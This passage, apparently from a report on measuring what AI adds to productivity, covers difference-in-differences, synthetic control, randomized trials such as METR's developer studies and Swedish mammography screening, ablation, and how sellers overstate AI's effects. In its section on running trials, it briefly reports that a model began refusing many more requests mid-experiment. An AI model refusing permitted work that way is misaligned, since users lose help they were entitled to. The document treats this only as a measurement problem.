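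To estimate what projects would have produced without Cursor, He and colleagues fitted a model only to data from months before adoption and from projects that never adopted it. They then subtracted the model's prediction for each adopter from its actual output. Adopters added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but the gains disappeared after two months. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, but showed no statistically significant increase over the whole period. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. An evaluator who looked only at the first month would have greatly overstated the lasting gain in speed.

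Adopters and matched projects had followed similar paths before adoption, as the method requires. But the estimated effect depends on which version of difference-in-differences is used. Three versions gave increases in lines added of 29%, 54% and 83%. For complexity, two of them gave increases of 42% and 26%, while the third gave a 4% decrease that could easily be chance. The most traditional version, which produced the 83%, can use projects that already have Cursor as controls for later adopters, so its baseline can include some of Cursor's own effects. He and colleagues prefer a version that avoids this, but they advise caution about the results on code quality.

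The comparison projects were probably not free of AI either, since developers can use ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot without leaving a trace in the code. The study therefore estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) found that commits rose by 36% when a coding agent was a project's first visible AI tool, but by only 3% when the project already used an AI code editor. The 3% estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. Projects that already used AI were also busier and more popular, which may explain some of the difference between the two results.

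### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single team is similar enough to serve as a comparison. The synthetic control method combines several teams, weighting them so that the mixture matches the adopter's output before adoption. Suppose the only teams working without the model are B, which is growing quickly, and C, which isn't growing at all (all figures are reports a month):

| | Six months before | Three months before | Last month before adoption | Six months after |
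|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report team | 74 | 77 | 80 | 100 |
| Team B | 88 | 94 | 100 | 112 |
| Team C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| Average of B and C | 74 | 77 | 80 | 88 |

Neither team B nor team C is an adequate comparison on its own. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 8 reports with team B as the comparison and 16 with team C. The average of the two teams' output matches the report team's output in all three earlier months and then reaches 88 reports, so the estimated effect is 12 reports.

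This assumes that the mixture would have kept matching the report team if that team had not adopted the model. The assumption fails if, for example, team B loses its biggest client or quietly starts using the model too. An evaluator can check it by choosing the weights from only the oldest records and seeing whether the mixture predicts the remaining months before adoption. With many teams and few months, some mixture will fit by luck.

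It also helps to repeat the calculation for each comparison team as if that team had adopted the model. If teams that changed nothing often show gaps of 12 reports, the report team's gap is not unusual. This check requires far more than two comparison teams.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, used a synthetic control design to study Microsoft engineers who took up the coding agents Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI in early 2026. They estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) than they would have without the agents. Microsoft's engineers had used other forms of Copilot for several years, so the 24% is what the agents added to those tools. Engineers who were already producing more code were more likely to try Copilot CLI, so directly comparing users with non-users would have been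 misleading.

The gain at Microsoft lasted throughout the roughly four-month study, whereas Cursor's gains in open-source projects faded after two months. One possible reason is that the Microsoft engineers had newer tools. He et al. also suggest that companies may keep using a tool that volunteers would abandon in frustration, and that companies' stricter code reviews may stop problems from building up.

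### When the baseline is wrong

If the report team gets a new manager in the same month it starts using the model, its records can't show how much of any change came from each. A comparison team helps only if it also gets a new manager.

After four Polish medical centers introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without the AI fell. But the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The heavier workload might explain the drop. Staggered adoption gives some protection against such coincidences, because a single event can't easily explain changes that begin in many different months.

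Teams that adopt AI early may already be improving. Suppose a team's monthly output has been growing by one report each month, and a manager raises that growth to three before buying the model. A projection based on the older trend would attribute the manager's improvement to the model. Matching on recent growth, as He and colleagues did, helps if the improvement already shows up in the records, but not if the manager has only just planned it. Teams may also adopt AI after a bad few months, when they would probably have recovered somewhat without it.

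Standards can also change. Suppose the manager becomes less strict because there are more drafts to check, and 8 of the 100 reports would have failed the old check. The team then produced 92 reports by the old standard, so the effect relative to the projection of 86 is 6 reports instead of 14. To test for this, the manager can grade a mix of old and new reports without knowing which are which.

The standard is harder to hold constant for code, because commits and lines of code vary in how much work they take. The projects that used Cursor added more lines, but their code also became more complex.

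### When people's skills change

A projection from past records estimates what a team would be producing if it had never adopted the model. Over time, this may differ from what the team could produce if it lost the model tomorrow. Suppose the team writes 100 reports a month with the model and the projection is 86, but the team is out of practice and could now write only 70 unaided. Adopting the model raised output by 14 reports, but losing it would reduce output by 30. The team could have written the other 16 if it had kept in practice, so the model did not add them. The figure of 30 is still the right one to use when planning for an outage.

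The customer-service study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests that unaided skill can also improve. During software outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions, agents who had been using it finished chats about 15 to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The benefit grew with months of use, and appeared among agents who had initially followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had often ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been unusual. But if the agents did learn from the assistant, the company would lose less productivity by removing it than it had gained by introducing it.

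The evidence for doctors is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies done without AI at the Polish centers, comparing the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of them before and 22.4% after. The review calls the drop an early signal, since changes in patients or season could also explain it.

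Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 31.9% of procedures before they had the AI, 39.5% while they had it and 36.3% afterward. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' rates in the first and last periods were nearly equal. The experienced doctors' rates did not change significantly at any stage.

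The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think a loss of skill may fade once people stop using the AI. But their results don't rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends to 24% lower odds of finding a polyp. Practice during the study might also have improved the less experienced doctors' performance, so a lack of change could hide some loss.

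People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a randomized study in which 52 developers learned to use a new programming library. Those who learned with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with about 67% for those who learned without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once that help was removed. Predictions based on their performance with help overestimated what they could do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern in many experiments, but does not take it as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

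If half the report team joined after the model arrived, the old records describe people who have since left. The manager can still use those records to estimate what adoption added, because without the model the company would have trained its new staff to write reports unaided. But to find out what the current staff could do alone, the manager would have to give them some work without the model. Even then, *When AI performs, what remains?* cautions that a drop in performance right after people lose AI help may partly reflect lower motivation or the need to adjust.

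## Comparing work with the AI present and with it removed

An estimate based on old records depends on how well past output predicts what the team would produce now without the model. An evaluator can avoid relying on that prediction by withholding the model from some current work and comparing the results.

### Randomizing people, tasks or time periods

The evaluator first has to decide what to randomize. One option is to randomize people, so that half the analysts on the report team work with the model throughout the trial and the other half work without it. Each analyst can then settle into one way of working, as they would outside the trial. But some analysts are much faster than others, and in a team of ten, most of the fast ones could easily end up in the same group by chance.

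Randomizing by task instead of by analyst reduces this problem. The evaluator flips a coin for each report, so every analyst writes some reports with the model and some without it, and differences between analysts largely cancel out. The trial also has more random assignments, because each analyst writes several reports. But what an analyst learns from the model on one report can carry over to the next, which they may have to write without it.

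The evaluator can also give the whole team the model in some randomly chosen weeks and not in others. This suits a team whose members constantly share drafts. But a report that the model half-finished on Friday counts toward the following week, when the team may not have the model. This carryover matters less if the periods are months, but then a year has only 12 periods to compare.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how participants affect each other. If analysts in the same office swap advice about the model, the evaluator should randomize whole offices.

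Companies often introduce new tools in stages because they can't give them to everyone at once. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed sees this as a cheap and neglected opportunity for experiments. If a company draws lots to decide who gets the tool first, the people still waiting form a control group. This avoids the bias that can arise when managers choose the order, as they did in the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Researchers can't use a phased rollout to measure long-term effects, though, because the control group disappears once everyone has the tool.

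### METR's first trial of AI-assisted programming

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomized tasks in the METR trial that found a slowdown, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects the developers already contributed to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

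Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Several earlier studies counted lines of code or code submissions, which can rise without a gain in productivity if AI writes wordier code or developers split their work into smaller pieces. When the developers in METR's trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had predicted the task would take, so counting lines would probably have shown a large gain.

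The developers completed 136 tasks with AI available and 110 without it. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI available happened to be slightly harder, judging by the predictions made before the coin flip. The 19% figure corrects for this.

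Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts who read a description of the study were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

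Becker and colleagues also recorded the developers' screens. With AI available, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues also checked 54 of the recordings for rule-breaking and found three cases of forbidden AI use. Developers left AI unused on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, so the trial measured the effect of permission to use AI, which differs somewhat from the effect of using it every time.

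Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects very well, and worked on large, complex code. The AI was often unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately. Still, the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers knew better, so the result is weak evidence about people working on unfamiliar or new software. The trial also used early-2025 tools, which are far weaker than today's.

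### The second trial and the people who refused

METR (2026) started another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a task largely on their own. The trial included 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks, and METR again randomized each one.

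| Participants | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative numbers mean that work was faster with AI. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this largely on conversations with them. It considers its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

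The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do about half their tasks by hand. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

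Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct for tasks that nobody submits. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and AI would halve the time on five of them and not affect the others. AI would save 10 of the 40 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six would take 24 hours without AI and 22 with it, so the trial would measure a saving of only about 8%.

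METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Some developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they had to work without AI. One finished none of the tasks he or she had to do without it. This can undo the balance that randomization created, because the unaided tasks that people do finish may be the easier ones. The average unaided time would then be too short, making AI look less helpful than it is.

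Agents also made time hard to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. If the agent takes an hour, adding that hour to both tasks counts it twice. Counting only the few minutes spent giving instructions and checking the result could miss the time lost to switching back and forth. Some developers also said the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work.

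METR concludes that its estimates probably understate how much AI helped these developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, tried to estimate by how much. Across the whole sample, AI sped up tasks by 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer who seemed to gain most, it was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the ones that gained most in the data, which raised the estimate to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a large speedup and does not present 20% as a best guess. But AI could have sped up the missing tasks more than any that developers submitted, as the 20-hour example suggests.

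METR has considered redesigning the trial by running shorter experiments with higher pay, or by giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also randomize developers, so that each one works either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but enthusiastic AI users might refuse to join in even greater numbers, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

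METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Besides the survey described earlier, METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff had actually spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made them. The method avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but its results depend on the accuracy of the language model's estimates.

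### Problems in running trials, and the cost of fixing them

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, in fields ranging from biology to law, also commonly worried about contamination, which occurs when people in the control group use the model. Suppose the report team would produce 80 reports a month if nobody used the model and 100 if everybody did. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses it, that group produces reports at a rate of 85 a month, and the trial finds a gain of 15 instead of 20.

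Researchers can monitor the control group, lend it laptops that block AI websites, or let participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they used AI. People on restricted laptops may also lose tools they would normally use. Excluding participants who cheated can make the control group look too capable, because those who cheated may have found the work hardest. Researchers can instead keep everyone and correct for the cheating. Dividing the measured gain of 15 by the three quarters of the control group who followed the rules gives the true gain of 20, but only if the researchers know how many people cheated and the AI helped them as much as it helped others. Paying participants for good results makes them try as hard as they would in real life, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

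AI can also help people who don't use it. An analyst without the model might copy a report structure that a colleague got from it. This is called spillover, and like contamination it makes a helpful AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can reduce it by scheduling the groups at different times, recruiting people who don't know each other, or randomizing whole offices. But if 200 analysts work in ten offices, randomizing offices leaves only ten units to compare, so the estimate becomes less precise. People who work in isolation may also learn to use AI more slowly than they would among colleagues.

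The AI may change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing many more requests than when the team designed its experiment. If an update reaches all participants at once, the trial still measures the average effect of a changing product. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group are effectively using different tools. A developer can prevent these changes by freezing one version during the study, but the researchers then depend on the developer's cooperation, and few people may still be using that version by the time they publish.

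Drug trials use placebos to hide who is receiving the treatment, but people know whether they are using a chatbot. Those who expect it to help may work with more confidence, or trust it when they shouldn't. Researchers can hide from graders which reports involved AI, but that takes extra work, and editing out signs of AI use might remove real differences in quality. Hiding this from graders also doesn't change the participants' expectations. A manager can reasonably count those expectations as part of the effect, since staff will have them in everyday use too, but a researcher trying to isolate what the model can do would want to exclude them.

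It can also be unclear what "without AI" means. In METR's first trial, developers working without AI could still use search engines, some of which use AI behind the scenes. The interviewees recommended that studies state exactly what the control group could use, and that researchers agree on standard sets of tools for common settings. Standard sets would make studies easier to compare, but they would need updating and might not match the baseline a particular decision requires.

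Keeping a study short and tightly controlled helps with most of these problems. But a short study can't show what happens once people have spent months learning to use the AI. This trade-off also affects trials that test whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology.

### Testing AI against a working human pipeline

In Sweden's national breast-screening program, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could improve on this by randomly assigning 105,934 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to the usual double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI determined whether each examination needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. It therefore took over some of the radiologists' work and helped with the rest.

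Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, had earlier reported the trial's figures for workload and cancers detected.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
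| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported reading detected more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Counting only the cancers detected would understate the benefit, because it would leave out the time saved. The benefit might look larger in a comparison with a single radiologist, but Sweden was not screening women that way before.

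Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because screening may have missed some of them. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading would not raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the 20% limit, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

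The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. So screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings. Chance could explain part of this gap. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening without AI. AI may have brought their diagnosis forward by a couple of years, which could be very valuable, or it may have found some that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, so many were potentially serious. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

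The trial also tested the AI's two functions together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from marking suspicious areas and how much came from choosing which examinations a second radiologist read.

### People alone, AI alone and both together

Many trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Also testing the AI by itself can show whether people are making good use of it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one trial that did this, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist working with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. In detecting cancer, the AI was about as good as the two radiologists, and adding one radiologist to it helped little.

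*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a trial of medical diagnosis in which doctors working on written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone who tested only the model would have expected it to help doctors much more than it did, and the doctors' scores alone might have suggested that the model was bad at diagnosis.

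Researchers could grade every answer in the diagnosis trial, but in many jobs a person's decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was right. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues worked out how to make a three-way comparison under these conditions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025). They studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can go free without paying (a signature bond). An algorithm uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation. They calculated the recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge only in a randomly chosen subset.

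A judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to grant a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which researchers can observe. The other is to impose cash bail on someone who would have done neither with a signature bond. Researchers can't observe this mistake, because they never see how that person would have behaved with one.

It is still possible to calculate whether the recommendations reduced the total number of mistakes. Suppose there are 100 arrested people in each group, and the judge grants 75 signature bonds in each. Without recommendations, 60 of the 75 cause no trouble and 15 do. With recommendations, 63 cause no trouble and 12 do. Let N be the unknown number out of 100 who would cause no trouble if they all got signature bonds. Because the assignment was random, N is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge's mistakes are then:

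Without recommendations: 15 + (N − 60) = N − 45

With recommendations: 12 + (N − 63) = N − 51

The recommendations prevent six mistakes whatever N is, even though nobody can tell how many mistakes the judge made in either group.

Assessing the algorithm by itself is harder, because it never made the decisions. But it can only do better or worse than the judge in cases where they disagree. In the paper's preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report 943 cases in which the judge saw no recommendation. In 195 of them, the algorithm favored cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, so the person's later behavior shows who was right. In another 89, the judge imposed cash bail and the algorithm favored a signature bond, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved with a signature bond. Assuming that none of the 89 would have caused trouble gives the best case for the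 algorithm, and assuming that all of them would have gives the worst. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest such range that the full data allow.

In the real data, seeing the recommendations raised the judge's rate of agreement with them from about 69.9% of cases to 75.5%, but it did not improve the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. When Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a large language model in the judge's place, it also did worse.

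These conclusions assume that recommendations in earlier cases did not affect how the judge decided later ones. If the judge had learned from the algorithm and applied its reasoning even in cases without a recommendation, the comparison could have missed some of the algorithm's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make this less likely.

### Removing one stage at a time

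When a pipeline uses AI at several stages, an evaluator may want to know which of them matter. The usual method is ablation, which means removing one component and measuring how much the result changes. It works well when each stage contributes independently. Otherwise, it can give misleading answers, as in these two invented pipelines, each of which produces 80 acceptable reports a month without AI and 100 with two AI tools:

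| AI tools in use | Pipeline 1: spreadsheet checker and final checker | Pipeline 2: drafting tool and final checker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 80 |
| First tool only | 97 | 82 |
| Final checker only | 96 | 80 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In pipeline 1, one tool checks the spreadsheets for mistakes and the other checks the finished reports. They mostly catch the same mistakes, so they can substitute for each other. The pipeline loses 4 reports if only the spreadsheet checker is removed and 3 if only the final checker is removed, but it would lose 20 if both were removed. Adding the individual losses gives 7, which understates AI's contribution.

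In pipeline 2, the tools depend on each other. The drafting tool writes more reports than the staff can check by hand, so it achieves little without the AI checker, which in turn achieves nothing without the extra drafts. Removing the drafting tool lowers output by 20 reports, and removing the checker lowers it by 18. Adding these losses gives 38, almost twice what AI contributes.

The solution is a factorial design, which tests every combination of tools, as the table does. Two tools have only four combinations, but ten have 1,024. A check that needs fewer tests is to remove all the AI tools at once, then add each one by itself to the pipeline without AI. In pipeline 1, adding the spreadsheet checker alone gains 17 reports, while removing only the checker from the full pipeline loses just 4. When these effects differ this much, the tool's value depends on which other tools are present, so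 no single number describes its contribution.

The evaluator also has to decide what will replace the AI at each stage. If the drafting tool is removed and nobody writes the drafts, the pipeline produces nothing, but that doesn't mean the tool was responsible for all 100 reports. In a comparison with how the team used to work, the staff should take over the drafting and have enough time to do it.

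### Removing AI from work rebuilt around it

Even removing every AI tool at once can overstate what AI added if the team has reorganized around it. Suppose that after adopting a model, a company transfers two analysts to another department and starts selling longer reports full of charts, which the model draws. If the model were then removed, the remaining staff could produce only 45 of these reports a month instead of 100. But the model did not add 55 reports, because if the company had never adopted it, it would have kept its analysts and its simpler reports. This problem can arise even if the staff have lost none of their ability to work unaided.

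METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) analyzes the same problem for individual workers, who change what they do when AI makes some tasks cheaper. Its example is an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, a document and a code submission each take one hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time needed for code, and the engineer now completes four documents and eight code submissions. An evaluator could measure the time AI saves on either set of tasks:

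Old tasks: 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with AI = 1.33, an uplift of 33%

New tasks: 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with AI = 1.5, an uplift of 50%

Neither the figure for the old tasks nor the figure for the new tasks measures how much more valuable the engineer's work has become. The figure for the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI does well. The figure for the new tasks is too high, because an engineer without AI would not have spent 12 hours producing that mix of work. Under METR's assumptions, the increase in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code submissions, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

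The gap widens as AI gets faster at some tasks. In another METR example, a code submission takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while the value of the engineer's work rises by 124%. In the extreme case, people take on projects only because AI has made them quick, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". AI may complete one in an hour instead of a month, but nobody would have done the work without it.

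In METR's second trial, some developers said they had begun choosing different tasks because of AI agents. The time saved on those tasks would tend to exceed the gain in value, whereas the tasks developers withheld made the measured time saving too small. These errors work in opposite directions, so it is hard to say how far the trial's figures are from the true gain in value.

METR's ranking also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. People who make that mistake may switch to tasks where AI is little help, so the uplift could be lower on their new tasks than on their old ones.

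A fairer experiment would give teams the same goal, staff and budget, randomly choose which can use AI, and let every team organize its work as it likes. It would have to run long enough for the teams with AI to reorganize. It would also need many teams, some of which would have to agree to work without AI for months.

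## How sellers and users overstate or understate what AI did

Most companies announce what AI has done for them without running an experiment like that. They publish the figures they have, and whoever picks the figures often benefits from making AI's effect look large or small.

### Activity, weak baselines and missing failures

The easiest figures to collect measure how much people use AI, such as the number of staff with an account or the share of new code written with AI, which is 75% at Google. People can raise these figures without doing any more useful work. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Amazon employees began gaming an internal AI leaderboard.

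AI use can also be common and change little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) found that more than two thirds of the executives surveyed regularly used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A firm that saw no such effect could still truthfully advertise that most of its executives use AI.

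A weak baseline can make even a measured improvement misleading. *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations of fluid flow. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline. For example, a comparison is weak if it sets a quick, rough machine-learning solution against a standard solver running at high accuracy. The standard solver would also be faster at a lower accuracy, so much of the speedup may come from the difference in accuracy settings.

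McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers tend to report successes and leave out failures. Suppose a company gives a model to 40 departments and it makes no difference in any of them. Output still varies by chance, so five departments might be up by 10% or more that quarter. Case studies of those five could be accurate in every detail, but would suggest a large gain to anyone who didn't know about the other 35.

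### Generalizing from one short task

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on GitHub Copilot. The researchers, some of whom worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, hired 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The programmers randomly given Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so Copilot cut the time by 56%, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

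The 56% cut in time is reasonable evidence about that version of Copilot on that task, but it doesn't show that Copilot speeds up programming in general by that much. Everyone wrote a standard exercise from an empty file, and nobody had to maintain the code afterward. If programmers spend a third of their week writing new code, cutting that time by 56% saves about 19% of the week. In the field experiments at large firms, programmers with AI completed 26% more tasks, which implies about 21% less time per task.

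### Asking people how much AI helped

Surveys are cheaper than experiments, but people often misjudge how much AI affects their speed. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated the benefit, while participants in the Copilot experiment underestimated it, guessing that it made them 35% more productive.

METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers has several weaknesses that make its high estimates hard to interpret. METR recruited people through GitHub, X, academic directories and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who like AI may have been more willing to answer.

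The wording of the questions also mattered. One asked how many months people would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked for much the same thing as a fraction of the value. Someone who answered "two months" to the first should have answered about half to the second, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers.

METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew how wrong people had been in the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or too cautious.

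The median respondent to METR's survey said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because employers receive most of the value of an employee's work.

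The survey is fairly good evidence that these workers believe AI helps them a lot and that the benefit is growing. It can't show how large the benefit is, because nobody observed the same people working without AI. METR suggests that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than people describing their own work.

### Saving time before a bottleneck

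Even an accurate figure for time saved doesn't show how many more results people produced. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published a study that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

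Suppose a lab can test 10 hypotheses a month. Its scientists used to come up with 12 a month, and with AI they come up with 30. The lab still tests only 10, so its backlog grows by 20 a month instead of 2. It will make more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better hypotheses, or if the scientists can use the time they save to run more experiments.

Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, told Gamble that it did not examine the quality of the labs' hypotheses, so it doesn't show whether labs are choosing better ones. He suspects many are worth considering. About half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

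Some of the saved time also goes into checking the AI's output. Almost nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on this, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If checking time hasn't already been subtracted from the seven hours saved, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains only a little over five.

As Hall notes, the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. It also had no control group, so it can't show that AI caused the backlogs, which would also grow if labs had less money for experiments. AI is still a plausible cause, since experiments remain expensive and slow, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also points out. The study included 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Those conversations can show what people use AI for, but not what they would have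 achieved without it.

### Human labor presented as AI

Companies sometimes credit AI with work that people did. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's shopping app offered to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help, except in some unusual cases.

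The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call center in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. According to the indictment, the CEO, Saniger, told employees to keep the automation rate secret and restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it. He raised more than $40 million. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

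Testing the app would not have exposed this, because customers got their sneakers either way. The difference mattered to investors, since a company that needs a worker for every purchase has to keep hiring as it grows. They needed to know how many purchases went through without a worker, and how long workers spent on the others.

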